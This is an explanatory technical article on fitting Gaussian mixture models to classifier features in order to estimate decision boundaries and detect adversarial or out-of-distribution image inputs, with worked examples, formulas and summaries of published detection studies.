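# Gaussian mixture models as decision-boundary estimates for telling adversarial inputs from clean ones

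## Classifiers, adversarial inputs and Gaussian mixtures

A Gaussian mixture model (GMM) is a probability density written as a weighted sum of Gaussian (bell-shaped) components, each with its own centre and spread. Statisticians have used them since the 1960s to find groups in data. In machine-learning security, researchers run ordinary inputs through a trained classifier, record the numbers it computes along the way, and fit a mixture to those numbers. The fitted mixture estimates where the classifier switches from one class to another and measures how typical an input is. Both help researchers judge whether someone has altered a new input to produce a wrong answer. Much of the experimental work used image classifiers of the late 2010s.

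### From an input to a probability

A neural classifier takes an input $x$ (for an image, its pixel values) and passes it through layers. A typical layer multiplies the incoming numbers by a matrix of weights, adds an offset and applies a simple nonlinear function, often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector of activations at a layer is the input's feature at that layer. Many detectors use features from the penultimate layer, the one just before the final linear layer.

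The final layer turns the feature $h$ into one raw score per class, $z = Wh + b$. These scores are the logits. The softmax function then converts them into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier's answer is the class with the largest $p_i$, and people often read that value as the classifier's confidence. This is risky because softmax ranks each class relative to the others and gives no absolute measure of confidence, as Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues (2019) point out in *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection*. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and so do logits of 102, 101 and 100, because only the differences matter. An input that resembles nothing in the training data still gets a full set of probabilities, and one of them may be close to 1.

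*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for ReLU networks. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. If almost any input is multiplied by a growing factor $\alpha$, it eventually stays in one region. The logits then change linearly with $\alpha$ at different rates, so the lead of the fastest-growing logit increases without limit and its softmax probability tends to 1. The only condition is that no two classes have identical weights in that region.

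The theorem does not apply directly to real images, because their pixel values are bounded, but the same paper also measured the problem on images. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, had an average top probability of 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test images, 0.800 on photographs of house numbers and 0.825 on smoothed random noise. When the researchers searched the neighbourhood of each noise image for the most confident answer, the average rose to 1.000.

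Not all classifiers have this flaw. Hein and colleagues also proved that a classifier whose scores are sums of Gaussian functions centred on the training points tends towards equal class probabilities far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) later showed that adding a suitably constructed extra class to an ordinary network prevents arbitrarily high confidence there. A Gaussian mixture's density also falls with distance from the data, which is much of its appeal as a check on softmax confidence.

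### Adversarial inputs and how attackers make them

An adversarial input is one altered on purpose, usually slightly, so that the model gives a wrong or forbidden output. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) sets out the common formal definition, in which $x'$ is adversarial if the model misclassifies it and $\mathcal{D}(x, x') \le \epsilon$, where $x$ is a natural input, $\mathcal{D}$ a measure of distance and $\epsilon$ a small limit. For images, $\mathcal{D}$ is usually the largest change to any pixel value ($L_\infty$), the Euclidean distance ($L_2$) or the number of changed pixels ($L_0$). An attack is targeted if it is meant to produce a particular wrong class and untargeted if any wrong class will do. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input, by contrast, comes from a source or class unlike the training data, and the term doesn't imply an attacker.

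A classifier can be highly confident when it misclassifies an adversarial input, so low confidence is not a reliable way to detect one. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, altered handwritten digits and found that one network misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Attacks differ in how far they move an input past the class boundary, the set of points where two classes tie. Suppose a toy classifier takes inputs with two coordinates, and the correct class's logit exceeds the wrong one's by $f(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$. The class boundary is the line $f(x) = 0$. At the point (3, 4), $f(x) = 20$. The margin, or distance to the boundary, is 20 divided by the length of the coefficient vector (3, 4), so it is 20/5 = 4.

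- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step, $x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$, changing every coordinate by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the classifier's loss $J$. With $\epsilon = 5$ it moves (3, 4) to (−2, −1), which is 3 units past the line; with $\epsilon = 2$ it falls short.
- Iterative attacks take many smaller steps and, after each, pull the input back inside the allowed distance from the original. The best known is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued is about as strong as an attack relying on gradients can be. The loss keeps rising beyond the boundary, so with an $L_2$ budget of 10 PGD ends 6 units past the line.
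- DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, treats the classifier as linear around the current point, steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation, repeats until the label changes, and lengthens the total change by 2%. Here it travels 4.08 units and stops 0.08 past the line.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack, from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that stops falling once the wrong class's logit leads by a chosen amount $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0$ the input ends at the line, and with $\kappa = 20$ it ends 4 units past, as deep in the wrong class as it began in the right one.

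DeepFool's changes were on average about five times smaller than FGSM's in the 2015 experiments. Inputs made with the default Carlini-Wagner setting, $\kappa = 0$, also tend to lie close to the boundary. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that a slight further change may restore their original answer. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) reports that high-confidence versions generally lie further from the boundary. Closeness to the boundary can therefore help detect one attack but not another. PGD, which need not stop near the boundary, is the standard benchmark attack according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

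It is not fully settled why small changes to an input have such large effects on a network's output. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed these effects to the nearly linear behaviour of networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that idea and found that clean inputs and their FGSM versions lie in different linear regions, with more nonlinearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one.

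### What the attacker knows

A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards agency NIST (2025) groups attackers by how much they know about the system. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and the architecture. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters.

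An adaptive attacker knows how the detector works and tries to defeat it together with the classifier. *RAID* (2020) contrasts this attacker with a static one, who has full access to the classifier but does not know there is a detector. NIST counts adaptive attacks as white-box, but older papers often do not. *Robust Detection of Adversarial Attacks by Modeling the Intrinsic Properties of Deep Neural Networks* (Zheng and Hong, 2018) uses "semi white-box" for an attacker who knows everything about the classifier and nothing about the defence, and "gray-box" for one who knows the architecture and the defence strategy but not the parameters. A good "white-box" result can therefore come from an experiment in which no attacker knew about the detector.

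Carlini and colleagues regard stopping attackers who don't know about a defense as necessary but far from sufficient. They start from Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that the defender must assume the method is public. Only small, replaceable secrets, such as fresh random numbers, may stay hidden.

### The mixture and how to fit it

For a feature $h$, a mixture with $K$ components has the density

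$$p(h) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \, \mathcal{N}(h \mid \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

where the weights $\pi_k$ are positive and add up to one, and component $k$ has mean $\mu_k$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$. In $d$ dimensions each Gaussian is

$$\mathcal{N}(h \mid \mu, \Sigma) = \frac{1}{(2\pi)^{d/2}|\Sigma|^{1/2}} \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)\right)$$

The $\pi$ in this formula is the usual constant, not a mixture weight. The quadratic expression in the exponent is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the mean but counts differences along high-variance directions less. The logarithm of $p(h)$ is the density score, and a low score indicates an unusual input.

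Zheng and Hong fit a separate mixture to the features of each class, using only natural training images, so they need no examples of attacks. Ahuja and colleagues do the same at several layers. They argue for allowing several components because a mixture can follow shapes that a single Gaussian fits poorly. For points scattered along the edge of an ellipse, ten components can trace the edge, whereas a single Gaussian peaks in the empty middle.

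No formula gives the best weights, means and covariances directly, because nothing in the data reveals which component each point belongs to. The expectation-maximization algorithm (EM) gets round this by alternating two steps from an initial guess. The expectation step computes, for each point $x_i$, the share that each component has in explaining it:

$$r_{ik} = \frac{\pi_k \, \mathcal{N}(x_i \mid \mu_k, \Sigma_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j \, \mathcal{N}(x_i \mid \mu_j, \Sigma_j)}$$

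The maximization step then re-estimates every component from the data, counting each point in proportion to its share.

Take the six numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 9, and fit two components, a left one and a right one. Start with equal weights, means of 3 and 7, and variances of 4. The point 4 lies 1 away from the left mean and 3 away from the right mean, which gives the right component a share of 0.27 in it. Its shares in all six points are 0.02, 0.05, 0.12, 0.27, 0.95 and 0.98, a total of 2.39. Its new weight is therefore 2.39/6, or 0.40, and its new mean, the average of the six numbers weighted by those shares, is 7.54. Further rounds repeat the calculation:

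| Round | Right component's share of the point 4 | Weights (left, right) | Means | Variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.50, 0.50 | 3.00, 7.00 | 4.00, 4.00 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.60, 0.40 | 2.49, 7.54 | 1.80, 4.33 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.63, 0.37 | 2.44, 8.02 | 1.22, 2.39 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.66, 0.34 | 2.49, 8.41 | 1.24, 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.67, 0.33 | 2.50, 8.50 | 1.25, 0.25 |

After the fourth round, nothing changes to two decimal places. A round of EM never lowers the likelihood of the data, but EM can settle on a peak that is not the highest, so practitioners usually run it from several starting points. It can also fail when a component shrinks onto a single data point, because the component's variance then falls towards zero and the likelihood grows without limit.

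More components always permit a fit at least as good, so likelihood alone cannot settle how many to use. A standard remedy, and the one Ahuja and colleagues adopt, is the Bayesian information criterion,

$$\mathrm{BIC} = m \ln n - 2 \ln \hat{L}$$

where $m$ is the number of free parameters, $n$ the number of data points and $\hat{L}$ the maximised likelihood. Lower is better. For the six numbers, one Gaussian has two parameters, a log-likelihood of −15.08 and a BIC of 33.7. Two components have five parameters (two means, two variances and one free weight), a log-likelihood of −11.39 and a BIC of 31.7, so the criterion prefers two. In high dimensions the penalty bites much harder, since a full covariance matrix for 100-dimensional features has 5,050 free entries per component.

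### Turning a score into a decision

A detector reduces each input to a single number and compares it with a threshold. If that number is a density score, inputs below the threshold count as suspect. Zheng and Hong set one threshold per class so that 95% or 99% of the natural training data passes.

The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold for suspicion scores tends to raise both rates. Suppose three clean inputs have scores of 1, 2 and 4, and three adversarial inputs have scores of 3, 5 and 6. With a threshold of 2.5, the detector flags all three adversarial inputs and one of the three clean ones. Raising the threshold to 4.5 removes the false positive, but the detector then misses the adversarial input with a score of 3.

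AUROC (the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate) sums up all thresholds at once. It equals the chance that a random adversarial input scores as more suspicious than a random clean one. In the example the adversarial input scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5. Values below that mean that the score points the wrong way, as softmax confidence did for Hein and colleagues: on their standard CIFAR-10 network it separated clean images from PGD-altered ones with an AUROC of 0.034, because the altered images nearly always received the higher confidence. (Those authors count clean inputs as the positives, so their "false positive rate" is the share of bad inputs that get through.)

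A detector with a high AUROC can still be impractical where attacks are rare. If one input in a thousand is adversarial, a detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5% raises more than fifty false alarms for each attack it catches.

### Two boundaries

In this literature, "boundary" can mean the class boundary, which separates one class from another, or the detection boundary, which separates the inputs that a detector accepts as clean from those it flags. Within a few paragraphs, Zheng and Hong use the word first for the class boundary that DeepFool crosses and then for the line that an earlier detector draws between natural and perturbed data. Mixtures make the two easy to confuse because a single fit supplies both. For example, Ahuja and colleagues use the same likelihoods for detection and for classification, where accuracy is generally close to that of softmax.

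The six numbers can also be treated as one-dimensional features of two classes, A (1 to 4) and B (8 and 9). Between the groups, the two weighted components are equal at about 6.6, which is the class boundary. A detector that flags every feature whose log density is below −4 accepts features from about 0 to 5 and from about 7.3 to 9.7, and the ends of those two intervals form its detection boundary. A detector that instead flags everything within one unit of the class boundary has its detection boundary at 5.6 and 7.6.

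Both detectors flag a feature of 6.6, but only the density detector flags a feature of −5. That second value lies more than eleven units from the class boundary, and the mixture assigns it to class A with near certainty, but its log density is −23.9. An attacker who moves a feature from 3 to 8.5 evades both detectors, because the altered input is at the peak of class B and far from the class boundary. If the two groups overlapped, the class boundary would pass through a region dense with clean inputs, and the margin detector would flag many that the density detector accepts.

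## How a fitted mixture yields a decision boundary

Researchers fit a mixture to the features of each class to get one density per class, which estimates how often features of that class fall in each part of feature space. Bayes' rule converts these densities into class probabilities, which determine the class boundary. The boundary can be flat, curved or split into separate pieces, depending mainly on the covariances.

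### From densities to log-odds

Take two classes, 0 and 1, with densities $p_0(h)$ and $p_1(h)$. Let $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ be their priors, the shares of inputs that belong to each class. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(y=1 \mid h) = \frac{\pi_1 p_1(h)}{\pi_0 p_0(h) + \pi_1 p_1(h)}$$

Both classes have the same denominator, so only the numerators matter for the decision. The logarithm of their ratio is the log-odds,

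$$g(h) = \log \pi_1 p_1(h) - \log \pi_0 p_0(h)$$

which is positive where class 1 is more probable, negative where class 0 is, and zero on the boundary. The probability of class 1 is $1/(1+e^{-g(h)})$.

Suppose each class is a single Gaussian and the two share a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ (tied covariance). The term $h^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h$ then appears in both exponents and cancels, leaving a linear function:

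$$g(h) = w^{\top}h + b, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0), \qquad b = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu_1^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_1 - \mu_0^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_0\right) + \log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}$$

The boundary is therefore a point in one dimension, a line in two, and a hyperplane in more. Changing the priors shifts the boundary without rotating it.

The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ tilts the boundary. Let the means be (0, 0) for class 0 and (4, 4) for class 1, with variances of 1 and 4 in the two coordinates, no correlation and equal priors. Then $w = (4, 1)$ and the boundary is the line $4h_1 + h_2 = 10$. The feature (1, 4) is closer in Euclidean distance to (4, 4) than to (0, 0) (3 units against 4.12), but the rule assigns it to class 0 because the distances are scaled by the standard deviations. The feature is one standard deviation from (0, 0) in the first coordinate and two in the second, while it is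 three standard deviations from (4, 4) in the first coordinate and matches it in the second.

If the classes have separate covariances, the quadratic terms no longer cancel:

$$g(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}(h-\mu_0)^{\top}\Sigma_0^{-1}(h-\mu_0) - \tfrac{1}{2}(h-\mu_1)^{\top}\Sigma_1^{-1}(h-\mu_1) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{|\Sigma_1|}{|\Sigma_0|} + \log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}$$

The boundary is now a quadratic surface, such as an ellipse or a hyperbola in two dimensions. Statisticians call the flat case linear discriminant analysis (LDA) and the curved one quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA). *Linear and Quadratic Discriminant Analysis*, a page in the guide to the Python library scikit-learn, derives both from Bayes' rule in this way.

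With several components per class, each density is a sum, and the log-odds become a difference of two log-sums:

$$g(h) = \log \sum_k \pi_{1k}\,\mathcal{N}(h \mid \mu_{1k}, \Sigma_{1k}) - \log \sum_k \pi_{0k}\,\mathcal{N}(h \mid \mu_{0k}, \Sigma_{0k})$$

Here $\pi_{ck}$ is the prior of class $c$ times the weight of its component $k$. The logarithm of a sum does not simplify, so this boundary has no general formula, although $g$ is easy to compute at any point. Near a point where one component dominates in each class, the boundary is close to the quadratic boundary for those two components.

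### Distance to the boundary

In the linear case the margin has an exact formula. Moving a distance $t$ in the direction of $w$ changes $g$ by $t\lVert w\rVert$, so the shortest route to $g = 0$ has length

$$m(h) = \frac{|g(h)|}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

In the two-dimensional example, $g$ is −10 at the mean (0, 0) and $\lVert w\rVert$ is $\sqrt{17}$, so the Euclidean margin is 2.43. Dividing $|g|$ by $\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma w}$ instead gives the margin in Mahalanobis distance, which is 2.24 at the same point. With more than two classes, each rival class has its own log-odds and its own flat boundary, and the margin is the distance to the nearest boundary.

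For curved boundaries a detector can use a first-order estimate,

$$m(h) \approx \frac{|g(h)|}{\lVert \nabla g(h) \rVert}$$

which treats $g$ as if it kept its present slope all the way to zero. DeepFool takes the same step when it attacks a network. For a mixture the gradient is simple to compute:

$$\nabla g(h) = \sum_k r_{1k}\,\Sigma_{1k}^{-1}(\mu_{1k}-h) - \sum_k r_{0k}\,\Sigma_{0k}^{-1}(\mu_{0k}-h)$$

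where $r_{ck}$ is the share of component $k$ in explaining $h$ within class $c$, as in the expectation step of EM. The estimate is exact when $g$ is linear and can be badly wrong when it is not.

All these distances are in feature space. A network can turn a small change in pixels into a large change in features, so a wide margin there does not guarantee that an attacker must change the image much.

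### A worked example

Let a feature be a single number $x$, with equal priors and means of 0 for class 0 and 4 for class 1. If both standard deviations are 1, then $w = 4$, $b = -8$ and

$$g(x) = 4x - 8$$

The boundary is at $x = 2$, halfway between the means. If class 0 were nine times as common as class 1, $b$ would fall by $\log 9$ and the boundary would move to 2.55, enlarging the region of the more common class.

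Now let class 1 have a standard deviation of 2. The log-odds become

$$g(x) = \frac{x^2}{2} - \frac{(x-4)^2}{8} - \log 2 = \frac{3x^2 + 8x - 16}{8} - \log 2$$

This quadratic is zero at about 1.66 and −4.33. The boundary at 1.66 is the expected one between the means. It has moved towards class 0 because class 1 now spreads further.

The second boundary lies on the far side of class 0 because the narrow density falls off faster than the wide one. At $x = -4.33$, the feature is 4.33 standard deviations from the mean of class 0 but only 4.16 from the mean of class 1. This difference offsets the wide density's lower peak, which is half as high, so the two densities are equal. Further left, both densities are low, but that of class 1 is higher. At $x = -6$, the mixture gives class 1 a probability of 0.992, even though the feature is four units closer to the mean of class 0.

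If the mixture is correct, only about 12 in a million clean features fall beyond this second boundary. Adversarial and OOD inputs do not have to follow the mixture, so their features can fall there far more often.

In the same example, the first-order estimate can overstate the margin. At $x = 0$, $g$ is −2.69 and its slope is 1, so the estimated margin is 2.69, while the true one is 1.66. Repeating the step from each new point quickly corrects this, giving successive positions of 2.69, 1.79 and 1.66. At $x = -1.33$, halfway between the two boundaries, the slope is zero and the estimate is infinite. The true margin there is 2.99, and the feature is an ordinary member of class 0, only 1.33 standard deviations from its mean.

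### Margin and density as separate signals

Returning to equal standard deviations of 1, the table gives the outputs of the mixture at four points.

| Feature $x$ | Probability of class 1 | Margin | Density score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | −2.9 |
| 4 | 0.9997 | 2 | −1.6 |
| 8 | above 0.9999 | 6 | −9.6 |
| 20 | above 0.9999 | 18 | −129.6 |

At $x = 2$ the mixture assigns both classes equal probability, but the feature is fairly typical. Its density is about a quarter of the peak value, and about 5% of clean features have a lower one, so a density detector set to pass 95% of clean data would barely accept it. A margin detector would flag it before any other feature, because its margin is zero. At $x = 20$ the classification is very clear, with a margin nine times that of a feature at the mean of class 1. Yet the feature is sixteen standard deviations from the nearest mean, and no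 clean input would plausibly produce it.

The log-odds and the density score combine the same two numbers differently. At a given feature, let $a_0 = \log \pi_0 p_0$ and $a_1 = \log \pi_1 p_1$. The log-odds are $a_1 - a_0$, and the density score is $\log(e^{a_0} + e^{a_1})$. Lowering both $a_0$ and $a_1$ by 100 lowers the density score by 100 but leaves the log-odds unchanged. A detector that receives only class probabilities therefore cannot recover the density score.

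### When the mixture's boundary is the classifier's own

The boundary derived so far is the mixture's, which may differ from the classifier's boundary, the one an attacker who targets the classifier crosses. At the penultimate layer, the classifier's boundary is flat and can be computed exactly from the final layer's weights $W$ and offsets $b$, without a mixture. At earlier layers, the rest of the network bends the boundary so that it has no simple formula, and a mixture offers a substitute that takes little compute.

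Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, gave the best-known reason to expect the two boundaries to agree. Extending the tied-covariance formula to any number of classes gives

$$P(y=c \mid h) = \frac{e^{w_c^{\top}h + b_c}}{\sum_j e^{w_j^{\top}h + b_j}}, \qquad w_c = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c, \qquad b_c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log \pi_c$$

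If the features of each class are Gaussian and all classes share the same covariance matrix, some softmax layer reproduces their class probabilities exactly. Lee and colleagues reasoned in the other direction, suggesting that because a trained network ends in a softmax layer, its features "might also follow" class-conditional Gaussians.

The word "might" carries a lot here, because the implication runs only one way. A softmax layer fixes $P(y \mid h)$, the class probabilities at each feature. It does not fix how often each feature occurs. Choose any density $q(h)$ over features, Gaussian or not, and multiply it by those class probabilities. The result is a consistent set of class densities, and every choice of $q$ gives the same classifier. This freedom remains even if the densities have to be Gaussian with tied covariance:

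| Means | Variance | Log-odds | Density score at $x = 2$ | Density score at $x = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 0.5 | $4x - 8$ | −1.6 | −290.3 |
| 0 and 4 | 1 | $4x - 8$ | −2.9 | −129.6 |
| −6 and 10 | 4 | $4x - 8$ | −9.6 | −14.8 |

All three rows have the same softmax layer, the same boundary and identical class probabilities everywhere, but they give very different estimates of how unusual a feature value of 20 is. Determining which row is right requires examining the features themselves.

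*Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) uses this freedom. It treats the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits as an unnormalised log density of the input. This quantity depends on the overall level of the logits as well as their differences. *Rethinking Feature Distribution for Loss Functions in Image Classification* (2018) notes that the softmax loss does not explicitly establish a likelihood, and adds a likelihood term to the training objective.

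### What measured features look like

Ahuja and colleagues tested the tied-covariance assumption by training a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST and plotting its two logits for each image. The two clusters had visibly different covariances. They ran no formal test and said none was needed. The result is also evidence against tied covariances in the penultimate layer, because the logits are a linear function of that layer's features, with weight matrix $W$. If those features were Gaussian with tied covariance $\Sigma$, both logit clusters would have covariance $W\Sigma W^{\top}$. A follow-up, *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (2020), again reported unequal covariances, this time using a network with a three-dimensional penultimate layer trained on the first four digits.

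How well a tied-covariance mixture describes a large network's feature vectors can depend on the training recipe. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, examined networks trained on ImageNet. In a Gaussian with 1,024 dimensions, nearly all the vectors of a class should have similar lengths, but in one network, SwinV2-B, the lengths had heavy tails and differed strongly between classes. Müller and Hein also scored how far the variances of individual classes depart from the shared estimate. The score was 0.26 for SwinV2-B, 0.24 for a vision transformer trained with the DeiT3 recipe, and 0.05 for another vision transformer of the same size trained with a different recipe.

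Studies agree less about which layers' features come closest to a Gaussian. According to the 2020 follow-up, a Gaussian with separate covariances is suitable only at the penultimate layer. *Igeood* (2022) applied a standard normality test to each coordinate of a DenseNet's features, and every layer passed comfortably except the penultimate one, which sometimes failed. The paper warns that the test looks at one coordinate at a time, and a vector can have normal coordinates without being jointly Gaussian. *Why CNN Features Are not Gaussian* (2024) found that the upper tails of features in convolutional networks, where a Gaussian fits badly, lengthen from layer to layer and contain the signal that matters most for classification.

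### What classification accuracy can and cannot establish

Accuracy is the evidence that researchers cite most often for the agreement between mixture and classifier. Lee and colleagues assigned each test image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance and matched the softmax accuracy of a 34-layer ResNet on three image sets. Ahuja and colleagues assigned images by likelihood and compared three kinds of density, again with softmax as the reference (accuracy in percent):

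| Rule | MNIST | CIFAR-10, ResNet | CIFAR-10, DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture per class, outermost layer | 98.9 | 90.2 | 90.3 |
| One Gaussian per class, separate covariances | 98.6 | 90.5 | 90.0 |
| One Gaussian per class, tied covariance | 98.6 | 89.9 | 89.8 |
| Mixture per class, innermost of three layers | 86.0 | 90.1 | 88.9 |
| Softmax | 99.0 | 89.1 | 89.1 |

On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the mixture at the outermost layer classified 90.2% of test images correctly, compared with 89.1% for softmax, which suggests that it captures what separates the classes. The main exception is the inner MNIST layer, where the mixture reached only 86.0% and the tied Gaussian reached 98.3%. Ahuja and colleagues note more generally that a mixture has many more parameters to estimate, which can hurt when training data are limited.

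The third row shows that tied covariance lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point at the outermost layer, even though Ahuja and colleagues had rejected it as a general description of features. If a wrong density classifies almost as well as a better one, good accuracy is weak evidence that a density has the right shape.

Two rules can be equally accurate and still have different boundaries. Rules that classify 90.2% and 89.1% of the same images correctly must disagree on at least 1.1% of them, and they disagree on as many as 20.7% if they make their mistakes on different images. Even if two rules rarely disagree on clean images, their boundaries may not be in exactly the same place, because most clean features are far from the boundary. In the equal-variance example, moving the boundary from 2 to 1.66 lowers accuracy only from 97.7% to 97.1%. But it also reduces the margin of a feature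 at 1.5 from 0.50 to 0.16, which may be enough to make the feature fail a margin detector.

The risk is greatest for attacks such as DeepFool, which stop just past the classifier's boundary. If the mixture's boundary is some distance from the classifier's, such an input will have a large margin under the mixture. A better check is to count how often the mixture and the classifier disagree, preferably on inputs near the classifier's boundary as well as on ordinary test images.

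### Neural collapse

One line of research has made that count for a very simple mixture rule. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training image classifiers long after they had stopped making errors on the training data. They used three network designs and seven datasets, and trained 480 models in total. As training went on, four things happened together at the penultimate layer:

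- The features of each class shrank towards their class mean, so that the spread within classes became negligible compared with the spread between them.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, approached equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as possible. For $C$ classes the cosine of each angle tends to $-1/(C-1)$, which for ten classes means an angle of about 96 degrees.
- The weight vectors of the final layer lined up with the class means.
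- The classifier's answer came to match the class with the nearest mean, and the share of test images on which the two differed tended to zero.

The last property follows from the others. Let $\mu_G$ be the overall mean. Once the weights are proportional to $\mu_c - \mu_G$, the largest logit belongs to the class with the largest inner product $\langle \mu_c - \mu_G,\, h - \mu_G\rangle$. The squared distance from $h$ to a class mean is

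$$\lVert h - \mu_c \rVert^2 = \lVert h - \mu_G \rVert^2 - 2\langle \mu_c - \mu_G,\, h - \mu_G\rangle + \lVert \mu_c - \mu_G \rVert^2$$

The first term is the same for every class, and so is the third if all the means have equal length. In that case, the class with the smallest distance has the largest logit.

Choosing the nearest mean is also the Bayes rule for a mixture with equal priors and the covariance $\sigma^2 I$ in every class, so after full collapse the classifier's boundary is that mixture's boundary. This is the best available argument that a mixture can recover the classifier's own boundary, and it does not depend on accuracy. It applies most directly to spherical covariances. A tied covariance estimated from the features gives the Mahalanobis boundary. Unless the leftover scatter is equally large in all directions, that boundary can place a feature in a different class from the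 nearest-mean rule, as it did for the feature (1, 4).

The argument for a Gaussian *shape* is weaker. Collapse means that the scatter around each mean shrinks, but a shrinking cloud of points can have any shape. Papyan and colleagues assume Gaussian noise, rather than measuring it, in their proof that the equal-angle arrangement is optimal for telling classes apart when the noise is small. The nearest-mean boundary does not depend on $\sigma$, so collapse does not determine the scale of the density score either. They also measured the shrinkage on training images, whereas a detector has to classify new ones.

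Kim and Yoon (2026) note in *MahaVar* that networks rarely reach perfect collapse, and they use a weaker condition in which every feature lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of its class mean and all the means are $K$ apart, with $\epsilon < K/2$. The mean nearest to a feature is then always its own class's mean. Every clean feature is also at least $K/2 - \epsilon$ from the boundary, so any feature closer than that would be suspect. Papyan and colleagues found some evidence that margins grow in input space too, since DeepFool needed larger changes to fool their networks as training continued.

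The symmetric arrangement also requires a space of at least $C-1$ dimensions, because $C$ means cannot all be equally far apart in fewer. Kim and Yoon give the example of ViT-B, a vision transformer whose 768-dimensional features have too few dimensions for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), a study of language models, lists the same requirement among the conditions for collapse, along with training past zero error.

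### A boundary between clean and adversarial scores

The same algebra also produces detection boundaries. Replace class 0 with "clean" and class 1 with "adversarial", and replace the feature with whatever score a detector computes. Fit one density to the scores of clean inputs and another to the scores of known attacks. The log-odds are now

$$g(s) = \log p_{\text{adv}}(s) - \log p_{\text{clean}}(s) + \log\frac{\pi_{\text{adv}}}{\pi_{\text{clean}}}$$

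and the detector flags an input when $g(s) > 0$. With equal priors, the threshold is the point where the two densities cross.

Fisher, Shahar and Resheff (2024), in *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection*, built a detector using fitted Gaussians. A fingerprint is a small random set of neurons from the last layers of the network, and its value is their average activation. For each class, they took clean images of that class and images of other classes that an attack had caused the network to misclassify as that class. They fitted a separate Gaussian to each group's fingerprint values and kept only fingerprints for which the two means were far enough apart relative to the spread. The average activation of many neurons is closer to Gaussian than that of a single neuron, provided the neurons are nearly independent. The paper's plots supported the Gaussian approximation.

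Fisher and colleagues classify a new image by adding up the log-likelihood ratios of many fingerprints and comparing the total with a threshold. This assumes that the fingerprints are independent given the class. In a simpler version, each fingerprint votes "attack" if its value is at least as probable under the attack density as under the clean one, so its vote changes exactly where its two Gaussians cross.

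In the earlier worked example, clean scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and adversarial scores have mean 4 and standard deviation 2. The crossing points are 1.66 and −4.33, so the detector flags scores above 1.66 or below −4.33. It catches 88% of attacks and wrongly flags 4.8% of clean inputs.

Those thresholds apply when attacks and clean inputs are equally common. If one input in a thousand is adversarial, the prior term lowers $g$ by 6.9 and the upper threshold rises to 3.90. Among 100,000 inputs, this change cuts false alarms from about 4,800 to about five, but the detector catches only 52 of the 100 attacks instead of 88. Which setting is better depends on how much harm a missed attack does, and an operator can adjust the threshold for that harm in the same way as for the prior.

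This approach requires a density for attacks, but attackers choose their own methods. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), which studies models that process images and text together, describes setting thresholds from adversarial data as infeasible in deployment because nobody knows what those data will look like. Like Zheng and Hong, it sets the threshold from clean data alone, for example so that 98% of clean images pass. Fisher and colleagues offer a similar fallback, a limit on the likelihood under the clean density. With these thresholds, the detector tests whether an input is unusual without comparing its likelihood under the clean and attack densities.

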